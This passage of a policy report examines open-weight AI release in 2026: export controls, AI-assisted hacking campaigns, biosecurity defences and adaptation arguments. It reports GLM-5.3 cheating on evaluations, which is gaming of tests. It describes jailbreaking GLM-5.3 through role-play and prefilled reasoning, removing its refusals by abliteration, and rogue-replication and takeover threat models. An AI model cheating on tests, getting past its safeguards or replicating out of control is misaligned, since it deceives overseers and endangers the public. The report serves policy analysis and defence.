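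Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the same days, and commentators quickly linked the two events. Z.ai offered the model to paying subscribers on 13 June, one day after the order, but published the weights only on 16 June, according to Interconnects and Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Interconnects found the Saturday launch unusual and thought that Z.ai wanted to take advantage of the mood against Anthropic. The order is unlikely to have caused the release, since Z.ai must have trained the model beforehand. GLM-5.2 was also no substitute for Mythos 5, because the later tests put its hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, a model from February. The two events still showed that Commerce could make an American company switch off a closed model within hours but had no comparable power over a Chinese company's weights once people around the world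 had copied them.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says this blocked the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless programming requests. Sobhan reports further conditions from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls.

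The episode gave the US government influence over other closed models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't consider the process optimal. Some European lawmakers called the American ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI. Foreign customers who fear losing access may prefer a model they can keep on their own machines, so strict control of closed models could increase demand for open-weight ones.

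### Z.ai's two-week delay

Chinese laboratories have often published model weights very quickly. Several told Interconnects that they could upload a model within hours of finishing its training, though preparing to serve more customers had recently slowed them down. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Z.ai moved more slowly with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and held the weights back for two weeks.

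Z.ai also opened a website listing the flaws its models had found. Axios reported that the company claimed more than 2,400 flaws and rated over 1,000 of them as high or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and others in widely used VMware and Apache software. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai alerted affected organisations before publishing the weights. It also offered to scan open-source projects' code for further flaws.

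The developer's delay created a small adaptation buffer. Its value depended on how many flaws the partners could find and software makers could repair in two weeks. Attackers can still exploit a repaired flaw on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the update, and two weeks is little time for a hospital or a power company to update old equipment. The partners also had to search all the software they cared about, while an attacker would need only one flaw they had missed. The delay therefore helped most with prominent software whose makers respond quickly.

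Z.ai decided whether to wait and for how long, but it may have taken the government's views into account. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, notes that Reuters reported in July on a meeting between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed options for limiting foreign access to the companies' most advanced models, including a ban on releasing them publicly. No direct evidence shows that this meeting led to the delay.

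### China's proposed export controls

Until the autumn, the Chinese government had allowed the release of the most capable Chinese models. Webster argued in August that it could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and must therefore have judged the risk of releases such as Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubted that fear of political dissent would change this judgement, because China already monitors its internet closely. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change it, and noted that testers had rated the best Chinese models well below American ones at hacking. That analysis concerned models released before GLM-5.3, which came much closer to the American models.

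On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep the technology under control and prevent non-state actors from using it against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

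Under the draft, companies could not export some technologies at all. According to Ding and Anderson, these include AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* adds models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code and important training methods of other advanced models. The newsletter ChinaTalk lists three thresholds and says that a model would need to meet only one.

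| Threshold in the draft | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None | The largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of this |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max | A developer can choose to build a slightly smaller model |
| Among the top ten worldwide on measures such as performance, usage or safety | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body, and existing rankings disagree |

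Reports differ on which models the licence requirement covers. The Straits Times says it covers large or highly ranked models that were also trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If that condition applies, fewer models would need a licence.

The draft restricts open weights less than its thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government promised simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. Running a covered model on foreign machines would count as an export, but a Chinese company that owned the machines could also qualify for an automatic licence. Whether the rules prevented any publication would therefore depend on officials' discretion. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, concluded that Beijing was making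 clear that it could shut off the supply but wasn't doing so. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, saw a potential shift in China's long support for open weights.

The announcement immediately required companies to register certain exports of the 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way. This requirement lasts until the revised list comes into force. It applies when a company sells or licenses a technology abroad, when a foreign owner takes control of it, and in any other case that the ministry later specifies. The form also covers exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suspects that this refers partly to publishing weights, because a developer that puts a model online signs no contract with the people who download it. Officials may simply want to know what companies export before deciding what to license.

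The ministries invited comments for a month, and in mid-November Ding and Anderson still described the ban as a proposal. ChinaTalk points out that the final rules won't cover weights that are already public, so a developer with a very large model almost ready has a reason to publish it before the rules are finalized.

### What companies changed before the rules were final

Several developers instead limited what they released. By mid-November Alibaba had released its newest Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach the point where they could do harm.

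Three of China's largest AI developers made changes within weeks of a draft rule that had no legal force. The timing suggests that the draft probably contributed. These companies need good relations with the government and can guess which models it will object to. They may also have had commercial reasons. Publishing weights lets other firms sell access to a model, so Alibaba could expect to earn more by keeping its best model closed. Chinese officials were also adding pressure in other ways. In early November the country's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers, and a standards body had begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models.

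Ding and Anderson report that the altered models have weaker offensive skills and better defensive ones, but they cite no independent measurement, so it is hard to say how much safer the models are. Further training may also restore a model's hacking skills, as GLM-5.3's rapid gains suggest, although few other groups have Z.ai's staff and equipment. Withholding the weights, as Alibaba did, is more reliable as long as nobody steals or distils the model.

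The Chinese government has influence over the companies that were publishing the best open-weight models in 2026. A Chinese control on their releases is therefore more effective than an American one, but it depends on a government that may later change its mind. Developers in other countries could take these companies' place if they were willing to publish. The American exemption for domestic open-weight models, if it still holds, would let American developers do so without a federal review.

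None of this affects weights that people have already downloaded, such as those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson also mention no reduction in hacking skills at DeepSeek, although researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used its model against organisations in 14 countries. If DeepSeek goes on publishing models with these skills intact, its progress will determine how long the other three companies' restraint delays the release of more capable hacking models.

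## For which dangers can defence keep up?

Attackers and defenders get an open-weight model on the same day. The offence-defence balance describes which side gains more when everyone has a capability. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why some weapons made territory easier to seize and others made it easier to hold. With AI, the balance varies by danger.

Four questions help to estimate whether defence can keep up with a danger. How fast can people deploy a defence? Is one successful attack catastrophic, or can society repair the damage? Do early attacks give warning of worse ones? Does the tool that helps attackers also help defenders?

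| | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy a defence | Hours to months for most software, years for old industrial equipment | Days for stockpiled masks, most of a year for a new vaccine in 2020 | Unknown |
| Is one success catastrophic? | Rarely, except against critical infrastructure | Possibly, if the disease spreads between people | Yes, in the worst case |
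| Do early attacks give warning? | Yes, constantly | Seldom | Perhaps, from small incidents |
| Do defenders gain from the same tool? | Yes, though often later than attackers | Partly, because trials and manufacturing stay slow | Only if they can trust their own AI systems |

### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

Much of cyber defence consists of removing flaws before attackers use them. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the software's maker, whose engineers reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a fix. They test the fix, because a hasty one could break the program for every customer, and then publish it as a patch. Each customer then has to learn that the patch exists, work out which machines need it, check that it won't disrupt other software, and install it. A hospital or power company may have to wait weeks for a planned shutdown before it can install the patch.

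AI speeds up finding software flaws more than fixing them or installing the patches. Unfixed reports can therefore pile up with the software's maker, and uninstalled patches with the system's owner. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike think frontier models are probably adding to the number of disclosed flaws while defenders have less time to fix each one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*.

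Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker corrected. Researchers often publish a proof of concept too, which is code showing that a flaw can be exploited. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike (2026) observed of flaws with a public proof of concept took place within 48 hours of the code's release. Most flaws never attract an attack, but an owner who patches once a month will often be too late for those that do.

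Patching can't help when attackers exploit a flaw before defenders know about it. In an earlier report covering 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) said that attackers had exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before their public disclosure. It also said that criminals who broke into one machine took an average of 29 minutes to move to another. Defenders therefore also need measures that limit the damage from unknown flaws, such as giving each account only the access it needs.

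### When both sides search with the same tool

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that growing investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a tool that finds any given flaw with probability p. Whenever defenders find a flaw, the patch reaches a share q of machines in time. If the two searches are independent, the average machine has

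100 × p × (1 − q × p)

flaws that attackers know about and can still use.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | All machines patched in time | 80% patched in time | 50% patched in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

If every owner patches in time, better tools for finding flaws make a program more dangerous for a while and then make it safe, because defenders come to find nearly every flaw that attackers find. If no more than half the machines get patches in time, every improvement in the tools helps attackers. The speed of installation therefore matters more as AI gets better at finding flaws.

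The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because two people using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But it also optimistically assumes that defenders search as hard as attackers do, and it leaves out new flaws that programmers introduce with each update.

A head start for defenders can make a large difference. If defenders can find 90% of the flaws while attackers can find only 50%, and patches reach 80% of machines in time, the average machine has 14 flaws that attackers can use, instead of the 30 it would have if both sides found half. Anthropic tried to create such a head start with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview from April. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The protection this gave depends on how many of those flaws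 software makers fixed and how many owners installed the fixes.

### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

The head start lasted less than five months, from April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August after its two-week delay. That fits the four-to-seven-month lag AISI had measured for earlier models. In September, Anthropic analysed how well GLM-5.3 could attack software and how easily a user could get past its safeguards.

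In one of Anthropic's own tests, models tried to achieve a full control-flow hijack, which lets an attacker decide what a running program does next. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. These percentages are low, but an attacker can try many targets and needs to succeed against only some of them.

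Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. According to Kumari, it combined them into an exploit that let a malicious page read any file on a visitor's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. They worked in isolated test environments, so these sessions provide little evidence about whether a defended company would have noticed the attack.

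GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass even without retraining the model. Prompting it to play an attacking agent worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of its reasoning for it, so that it seemed to have already agreed to help, worked 92% of the time. Fasano and colleagues report that their simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

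The original GLM-5.3 refused plainly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. After Anthropic used abliteration to suppress its refusals, the model refused only 6% of such requests and still did most normal tasks well. Tom's Hardware pointed out that running the full GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power, which may deter amateurs but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

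### Attacks with open-weight models in late 2026

By October, security companies were seeing models of this kind in real attacks. Many attackers used ARTEX, a free program built for penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. ARTEX connects a separate language model to hacking tools, divides the work among several agents, and keeps a shared record of what the model finds. A person sets the goal and can intervene.

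The largest reported campaign came from a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. The group ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, together with a second commercial model (CrowdStrike, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). In 11 days from 17 October, it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Its targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers.

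It is less clear how many attacks succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the group had broken into nine organisations, where it installed a hidden way to get back in. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop about 140 targets were compromised, including intrusions in which the company had only moderate confidence.

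The main change was in speed and scale. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, said that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In a separate campaign, the Chinese-linked group Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In another case, an agent searched public code for passwords and was stealing data from a cloud service five minutes later.

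Criminals with fewer resources also benefited. A Chinese-speaking attacker stole customer data from South Korean financial firms, mostly using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and partly GLM-5.3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports breaches affecting 25,000 people at one bank and 40,000 at another. The attacker also used closed models, including Claude, which he asked for help finding places to sell the data.

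The attacks in these cases may not have depended on published weights. The FBI said in November that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX systems, and that attackers chose DeepSeek's Flash models for their ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards. A closed model with the same three qualities could have worked equally well. Some attackers avoided paying for models altogether. *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) describes an operation in which attackers stole access keys for AI services and used those services to search for more keys.

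Publication still makes such attacks harder to stop. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Meyers thought Vapor Panda might have run models on its own machines to save money. DeepSeek could not have cut off access to models run that way. ARTEX's developer removed its code from GitHub on 8 October because of the abuse, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles on the public internet.

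### How well defenders coped

The attacks relied mostly on old weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed their lower cost largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", and said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new. Vapor Panda got into one Greek government body with authentication keys from a 2022 file, and the organisation had probably never changed those keys.

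Current attack tools are also noisy. ARTEX works by rapid trial and error, which produces hundreds of log entries, and it leaves its own name in files and accounts. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google researcher who called the activity a "warning shot" from unskilled attackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a person in control. The description of the attackers as unskilled fits Vapor Panda poorly, since Meyers considers the group sophisticated. After studying a separate campaign, the security company Kaspersky concluded that AI had not yet created fundamentally new problems for detection.

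Defenders can use an attacking agent's noise to detect it. The NCSC recommends planting honeytokens, such as false passwords that no legitimate user would touch, so that an agent testing everything it finds sets off an alarm. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists this among eight measures, most of which any competent security team could start immediately. However, the NCSC expects attackers to eventually build quieter tools.

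Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to shut down an important system can take an hour. He adds that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but cheap agents can study a small company's forgotten websites and old code just as closely. He recommends removing every service, account and feature that people don't need, which protects against undiscovered flaws.

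AI can help defenders respond faster, and an open-weight model is sometimes the best choice. When closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation, the company used an open-weight model, which also let it keep passwords and other sensitive evidence on its own machines. This is a reason not to limit defenders to heavily restricted models, although approved access for security teams could solve part of the problem without publishing any weights.

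Nevertheless, attackers find it easier than defenders to hand work over to AI. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defensive agent can itself cause damage, for example by wrongly shutting down a payment system. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also starts from the point that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. The agency expects AI to become the best defence once organisations have learned to run it safely.

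Of the three dangers, societies can adapt best to cyberattack. Most of its harm is repairable, attackers reveal their methods every day, and patches are very easy to copy. The clearest exception is critical infrastructure. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes energy companies with old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet. Some can't take modern security updates, and replacing them takes years. An attack that cuts off power or water can kill people, so these organisations benefit most from delaying the most capable hacking models.

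### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Biological attacks differ because the attacker has to do physical work. A model may explain a procedure correctly, but a novice can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that cells are dying. Testing models on written biology questions is therefore not enough to establish how much they help an attacker.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in practice in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly gave some of 153 novices access to language models, while the rest had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from genetic material. The main endpoint was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with language models did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That is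 about four people against five, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. After the trial, the researchers combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. Because this estimate was post hoc, it also deserves less weight than the endpoint the researchers had chosen in advance.

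The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into capable virologists. It can't rule out a modest benefit, and it didn't test the much stronger models released in 2026 or trained biologists. Trained biologists might gain more because they already have the manual skills and need help only with a particular obstacle. If hands-on skill remains the main barrier, publishing a model's knowledge adds less danger than written tests suggest. That barrier could weaken as models get better at diagnosing failed experiments from photographs, or as commercial laboratories automate more of the work.

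### Defences that remain when the knowledge is public

Screening DNA orders prevents some attacks even if the attacker has perfect instructions. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies instead of making it. A company that screens compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The comparison takes little time, but staff may need a few days to look into a suspicious order. Screening has been largely voluntary, so someone turned away by one company can look for another that doesn't screen. Getting every supplier to screen, through national laws and agreements covering suppliers abroad, would probably take years.

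AI can also make the screening software less effective. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, used openly available AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. This resembles software patching, with the advantage that only a modest number of DNA suppliers, rather than millions of computer owners, have to install the update. The remaining 3% could still matter if an attacker can make many attempts.

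If an attack gets past these controls, health authorities have to notice it. Doctors may recognise a known disease within days of the first severe cases, but an unfamiliar one that resembles influenza could spread for weeks. Laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in sewage or in samples from hospital patients, but this takes several days even with established equipment, and by then people are already infected. A city that hasn't built such a system would need months to find staff, choose sites and learn what normal samples look like.

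Protective equipment is the fastest defence against an airborne disease, because masks and filters work before anyone has identified the pathogen. A government could distribute stockpiled respirators to essential workers within days. Without a stockpile, it would have to wait for factories to expand, and in 2020 hospitals were short of masks for months. Better ventilation and air filters also help, but fitting them throughout a country's buildings would take years.

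Vaccines are slower even when the science goes well. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer in an American trial received a vaccine about nine weeks later. Britain authorised its first vaccine in December, and most of the world waited longer for doses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants a vaccine to be ready for use within 100 days of a new threat being identified. Nobody has yet managed this for a new pandemic. Scientists had also studied related coronaviruses for years before 2020, and an attacker might choose a pathogen without such earlier research.

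Even 100 days is long compared with the spread of an epidemic. If 100 people are infected and the total doubles every week, it reaches about two million by day 100:

100 × 2^(100/7) ≈ 2,000,000.

If masks, ventilation and isolation slow the doubling to every three weeks, the total is only about 2,700. The calculation assumes steady growth, which real epidemics don't have, but it shows why vaccine research can't replace early detection and protective equipment.

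Defenders also get little practice against biological attacks. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody died. Investigators established what had happened only years later, so the authorities got no timely warning from the failed attack. AI can help scientists design vaccines and read genetic data, but it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond sooner in a trial, and factories still have to produce each dose. A society can greatly reduce the harm from a non-contagious agent or a slow outbreak. Against a fast-spreading pathogen, the defences available in 2026 would probably be too slow to prevent very large losses, which strengthens the case for keeping models with serious biological capabilities closed while governments build better defences.

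### Loss of control in openly available systems

Societies have hardly any experience of adapting to loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are a small example, but OpenAI ran them and could shut them down. If a downloaded model did the same, investigators would first have to find out whose machines it was running on.

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024), in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, examined how AI agents might sustain themselves without human control. The agents would have to earn or steal money, rent computers, copy themselves onto those computers and avoid being switched off. The researchers found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale. An agent based on an open-weight model would not even have to steal its own weights, as one based on a closed model would, because they are already public.

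Attackers have now shown that part of this sequence can work. The operation that used stolen keys to pay for its search for more keys acquired its own computing resources, though people had set it up and wanted it to continue. Open-weight models also sometimes violate instructions, as the security company Irregular found in some evaluations of GLM-5.3 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Cheating in a test doesn't show that an AI could survive on the internet while people try to remove it, and nobody has publicly documented an AI doing that.

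Proposals for containment begin with ordinary security. An organisation that runs an agent can restrict which files, accounts and networks it can reach, keep records that it can't alter, and make sure someone can stop the agent. Companies that rent out computers could agree in advance how to report and shut down an escaped system, and banks could freeze its accounts. To recover, organisations would need backups that the system couldn't have altered and ways of running essential services without the affected computers. Many of these measures also help against human hackers, so they are worth having even if loss of control never happens.

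Defences would work best against an AI system that has limited ability and depends on a few hosts. Removing one that has spread widely would be much harder. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of machines, even though Microsoft had published a patch the month before. Security companies were still finding infections a decade later. A capable AI system might also devise new methods of attack or persuade people to help it, which Conficker couldn't do.

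In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considered three last resorts against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Governments could shut down the internet, destroy electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, or release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system. He doubted that the available options would be effective. The first two would also do enormous harm to the societies they were meant to protect. The third would require defenders to trust another powerful AI system when they had the most reason to doubt it.

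Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies risks to human survival, made a more basic objection in *Existential Risks* (2002). People normally learn to manage a danger by suffering from it and then improving their defences, but they can't do this with a disaster that leaves no survivors, or leaves survivors unable to act. So a policy of adapting after the event can't cover the worst outcomes, however well it works for smaller ones.

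The objection doesn't apply to every loss of control. Some escaped systems might only steal money or disrupt a few companies, and responding to them could teach people how to contain stronger ones. Those who favour adaptation may expect, as the writer Scott Alexander does, that small disasters will come first. But a capable system with reason to avoid attention might do nothing alarming until people could no longer stop it. Defenders would then have had no chance to practise on that system's weaker predecessors, and open-weight copies already in circulation would limit what they could shut down.

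## What is the case for accepting a less safe world and adapting to it?

People can support adaptation while doubting today's defences. Many supporters expect prevention to fail sooner or later and would rather plan for a less safe world than be surprised by one. Others object mainly to the sacrifices prevention would require, or think campaigners would waste their influence by demanding it now.

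### Using the lag to prepare

Toner accepts most of an argument common among people who worry about AI safety. She agrees that better AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that society can't reliably stop them. She also agrees that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects the conclusion that the only way to manage the risk is to keep such models out of the public's hands. Because any fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper to reproduce, a permanent barrier would have to cover more people every year and would work less well. Chip controls may limit who can build an enormous computing cluster, but she considers them useless against someone with eight graphics processors in a basement.

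Toner also criticises open-source supporters who stop at showing that a ban would be oppressive and ineffective, because that doesn't reduce the danger. She proposes using the lag to prepare. While only closed models have a hacking capability, governments would help power and water companies rework their security, encourage firms to build defensive software with the best models available, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, they would extend the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and fund medicines that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch.

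She sees two ways to gain time. Developers can hold back open releases for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting which capabilities are coming. A simple sum shows what each is worth. Suppose a defence takes D months to build, people start work F months before the capability first appears in a closed model, and open-weight models acquire it L months after that. Society is then exposed for

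D − F − L

months. If the defence takes 24 months, the lag is six months and nobody had advance warning, the exposure lasts 18 months. A year's warning would cut it to six months, and delaying the open release by another six would remove it. A month of warning is worth as much as a month of delay, and it doesn't deprive anyone of a model.

But recent lags have been short compared with the time defences need. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking, while an energy company may need years to replace old equipment. Toner admits that the time may be too short, and that the plan could fail if AI advances very quickly. If several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". Suppose a new dangerous capability appears in closed models every 12 months and in open models six months later. If the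 same people have to build every defence, each defence takes 18 months, and they get no advance warning, society is exposed to the first capability for 12 months, the second for 18 and the third for 24.

She answers that making the most of short periods is still a better use of effort than restricting access. This has some merit. Many defences work against more than one threat, so the second may take less time than the first, and a half-finished defence still prevents some harm. Very fast progress would also make a permanent barrier fail sooner. But the delays she supports need some of the same powers as the barrier she rejects, because delaying a release by a year requires the power to stop a company like Moonshot from publishing during that time.

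Toner does not extend the argument to AI takeover. She suspects that many advocates of prevention worry about takeover at least as much as misuse, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

A government that accepts Toner's argument still has to decide how to use the time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) consider what else could reduce the harm once a capability has spread to a given extent. They organise the options around the chain of events that leads to harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Prevention acts on development and spread. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider damage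 if it does.

A terrorist group might want to use an open-weight model to black out a city. Avoidance means stopping the group from trying. Countries can agree to help each other find and prosecute attackers, and better intrusion detection makes the group more likely to be caught. If it attacks anyway, the power company's defenses can include AI tools that have already found and fixed flaws in its software, and warnings from other companies that have seen the same methods. If the attack still succeeds, the remedy includes backup power for hospitals, a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid, and compensation for people who lost money.

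The expected yearly harm is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, multiplied by the damage from a success. If each stage of adaptation halves a different one of these numbers, the harm falls to an eighth. Different organisations can work on each stage, so a failure at the power company doesn't stop hospitals from running their generators. However, if the open-weight model also makes attempts ten times as common, a society could adapt this well and still face 25% more harm than before.

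Governments already divide their effort on climate change between cutting emissions and adapting, for example by building flood defences. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. They also point out that some adaptation happens by itself, but that it usually benefits from deliberate planning. For example, fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past, partly because people learned to be careful and partly because governments set speed limits and ran safety campaigns.

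The framework is weakest where the damage can't be repaired. No compensation scheme can make up for a pandemic that kills millions, so society would have to rely almost entirely on avoidance and defence. Institutions may also act too slowly. Societies took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers became widely understood, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than governments can respond. They don't claim that the measures they list would work.

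They reply in part that adaptation complements controls on models, and they recommend staged release to give society more time. A government can also look for its weak points in advance. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how exposed a country is, how well it could respond immediately after an attack, and what it is doing to become safer in the long run. Indicators might include how quickly organisations install patches, how large medical stockpiles are, and whether suppliers screen DNA orders.

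When they tried this method on Australia using public data, they found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, supply chains for health emergencies and the government's own cybersecurity. But they had no benchmark for how much resilience is enough and found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. A government can use the method to decide where to spend money, but not yet to establish that the country is ready for a particular model to become public.

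### The cost of control

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how prevention would affect everyone else. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary" and therefore harder to justify. These are acting on harm that is expected but not yet seen, restricting people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal democratic process. A ban on publishing capable models would have the first two, and a ban imposed by executive order would have all three.

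Narayanan and Kapoor expect a ban on open models to grow. To keep dangerous capabilities from the public, a government would have to license new models and restrict access to closed ones as well, since attackers can use those too. It might then want to control what researchers publish or where they travel. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of control to say in advance where they would stop. Nuclear nonproliferation was also difficult, requiring inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but governments could build the system around enriched uranium, which is physically hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable bottleneck in AI.

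Surveillance could increase inside AI services too. Someone planning a phishing attack can ask a model for a persuasive email without mentioning the plan, and the model can't distinguish the request from ordinary marketing. The developer could give the model more information, such as the user's search history, but it would then collect private data from millions of innocent people to catch a few criminals. "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, concludes that the main defences should be where attacks arrive, such as email filters and browsers.

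They also worry about concentrated power. If only a few companies are allowed to offer capable models, many services will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Independent researchers would also lose the deep access they need to study how the models fail.

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter organised by Microsoft make a similar argument. They compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. In their view, open weights let a small business or hospital adapt a model to its needs, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one supplier. They warn that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see. They ask Washington to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid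 premature restrictions. They also want it to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

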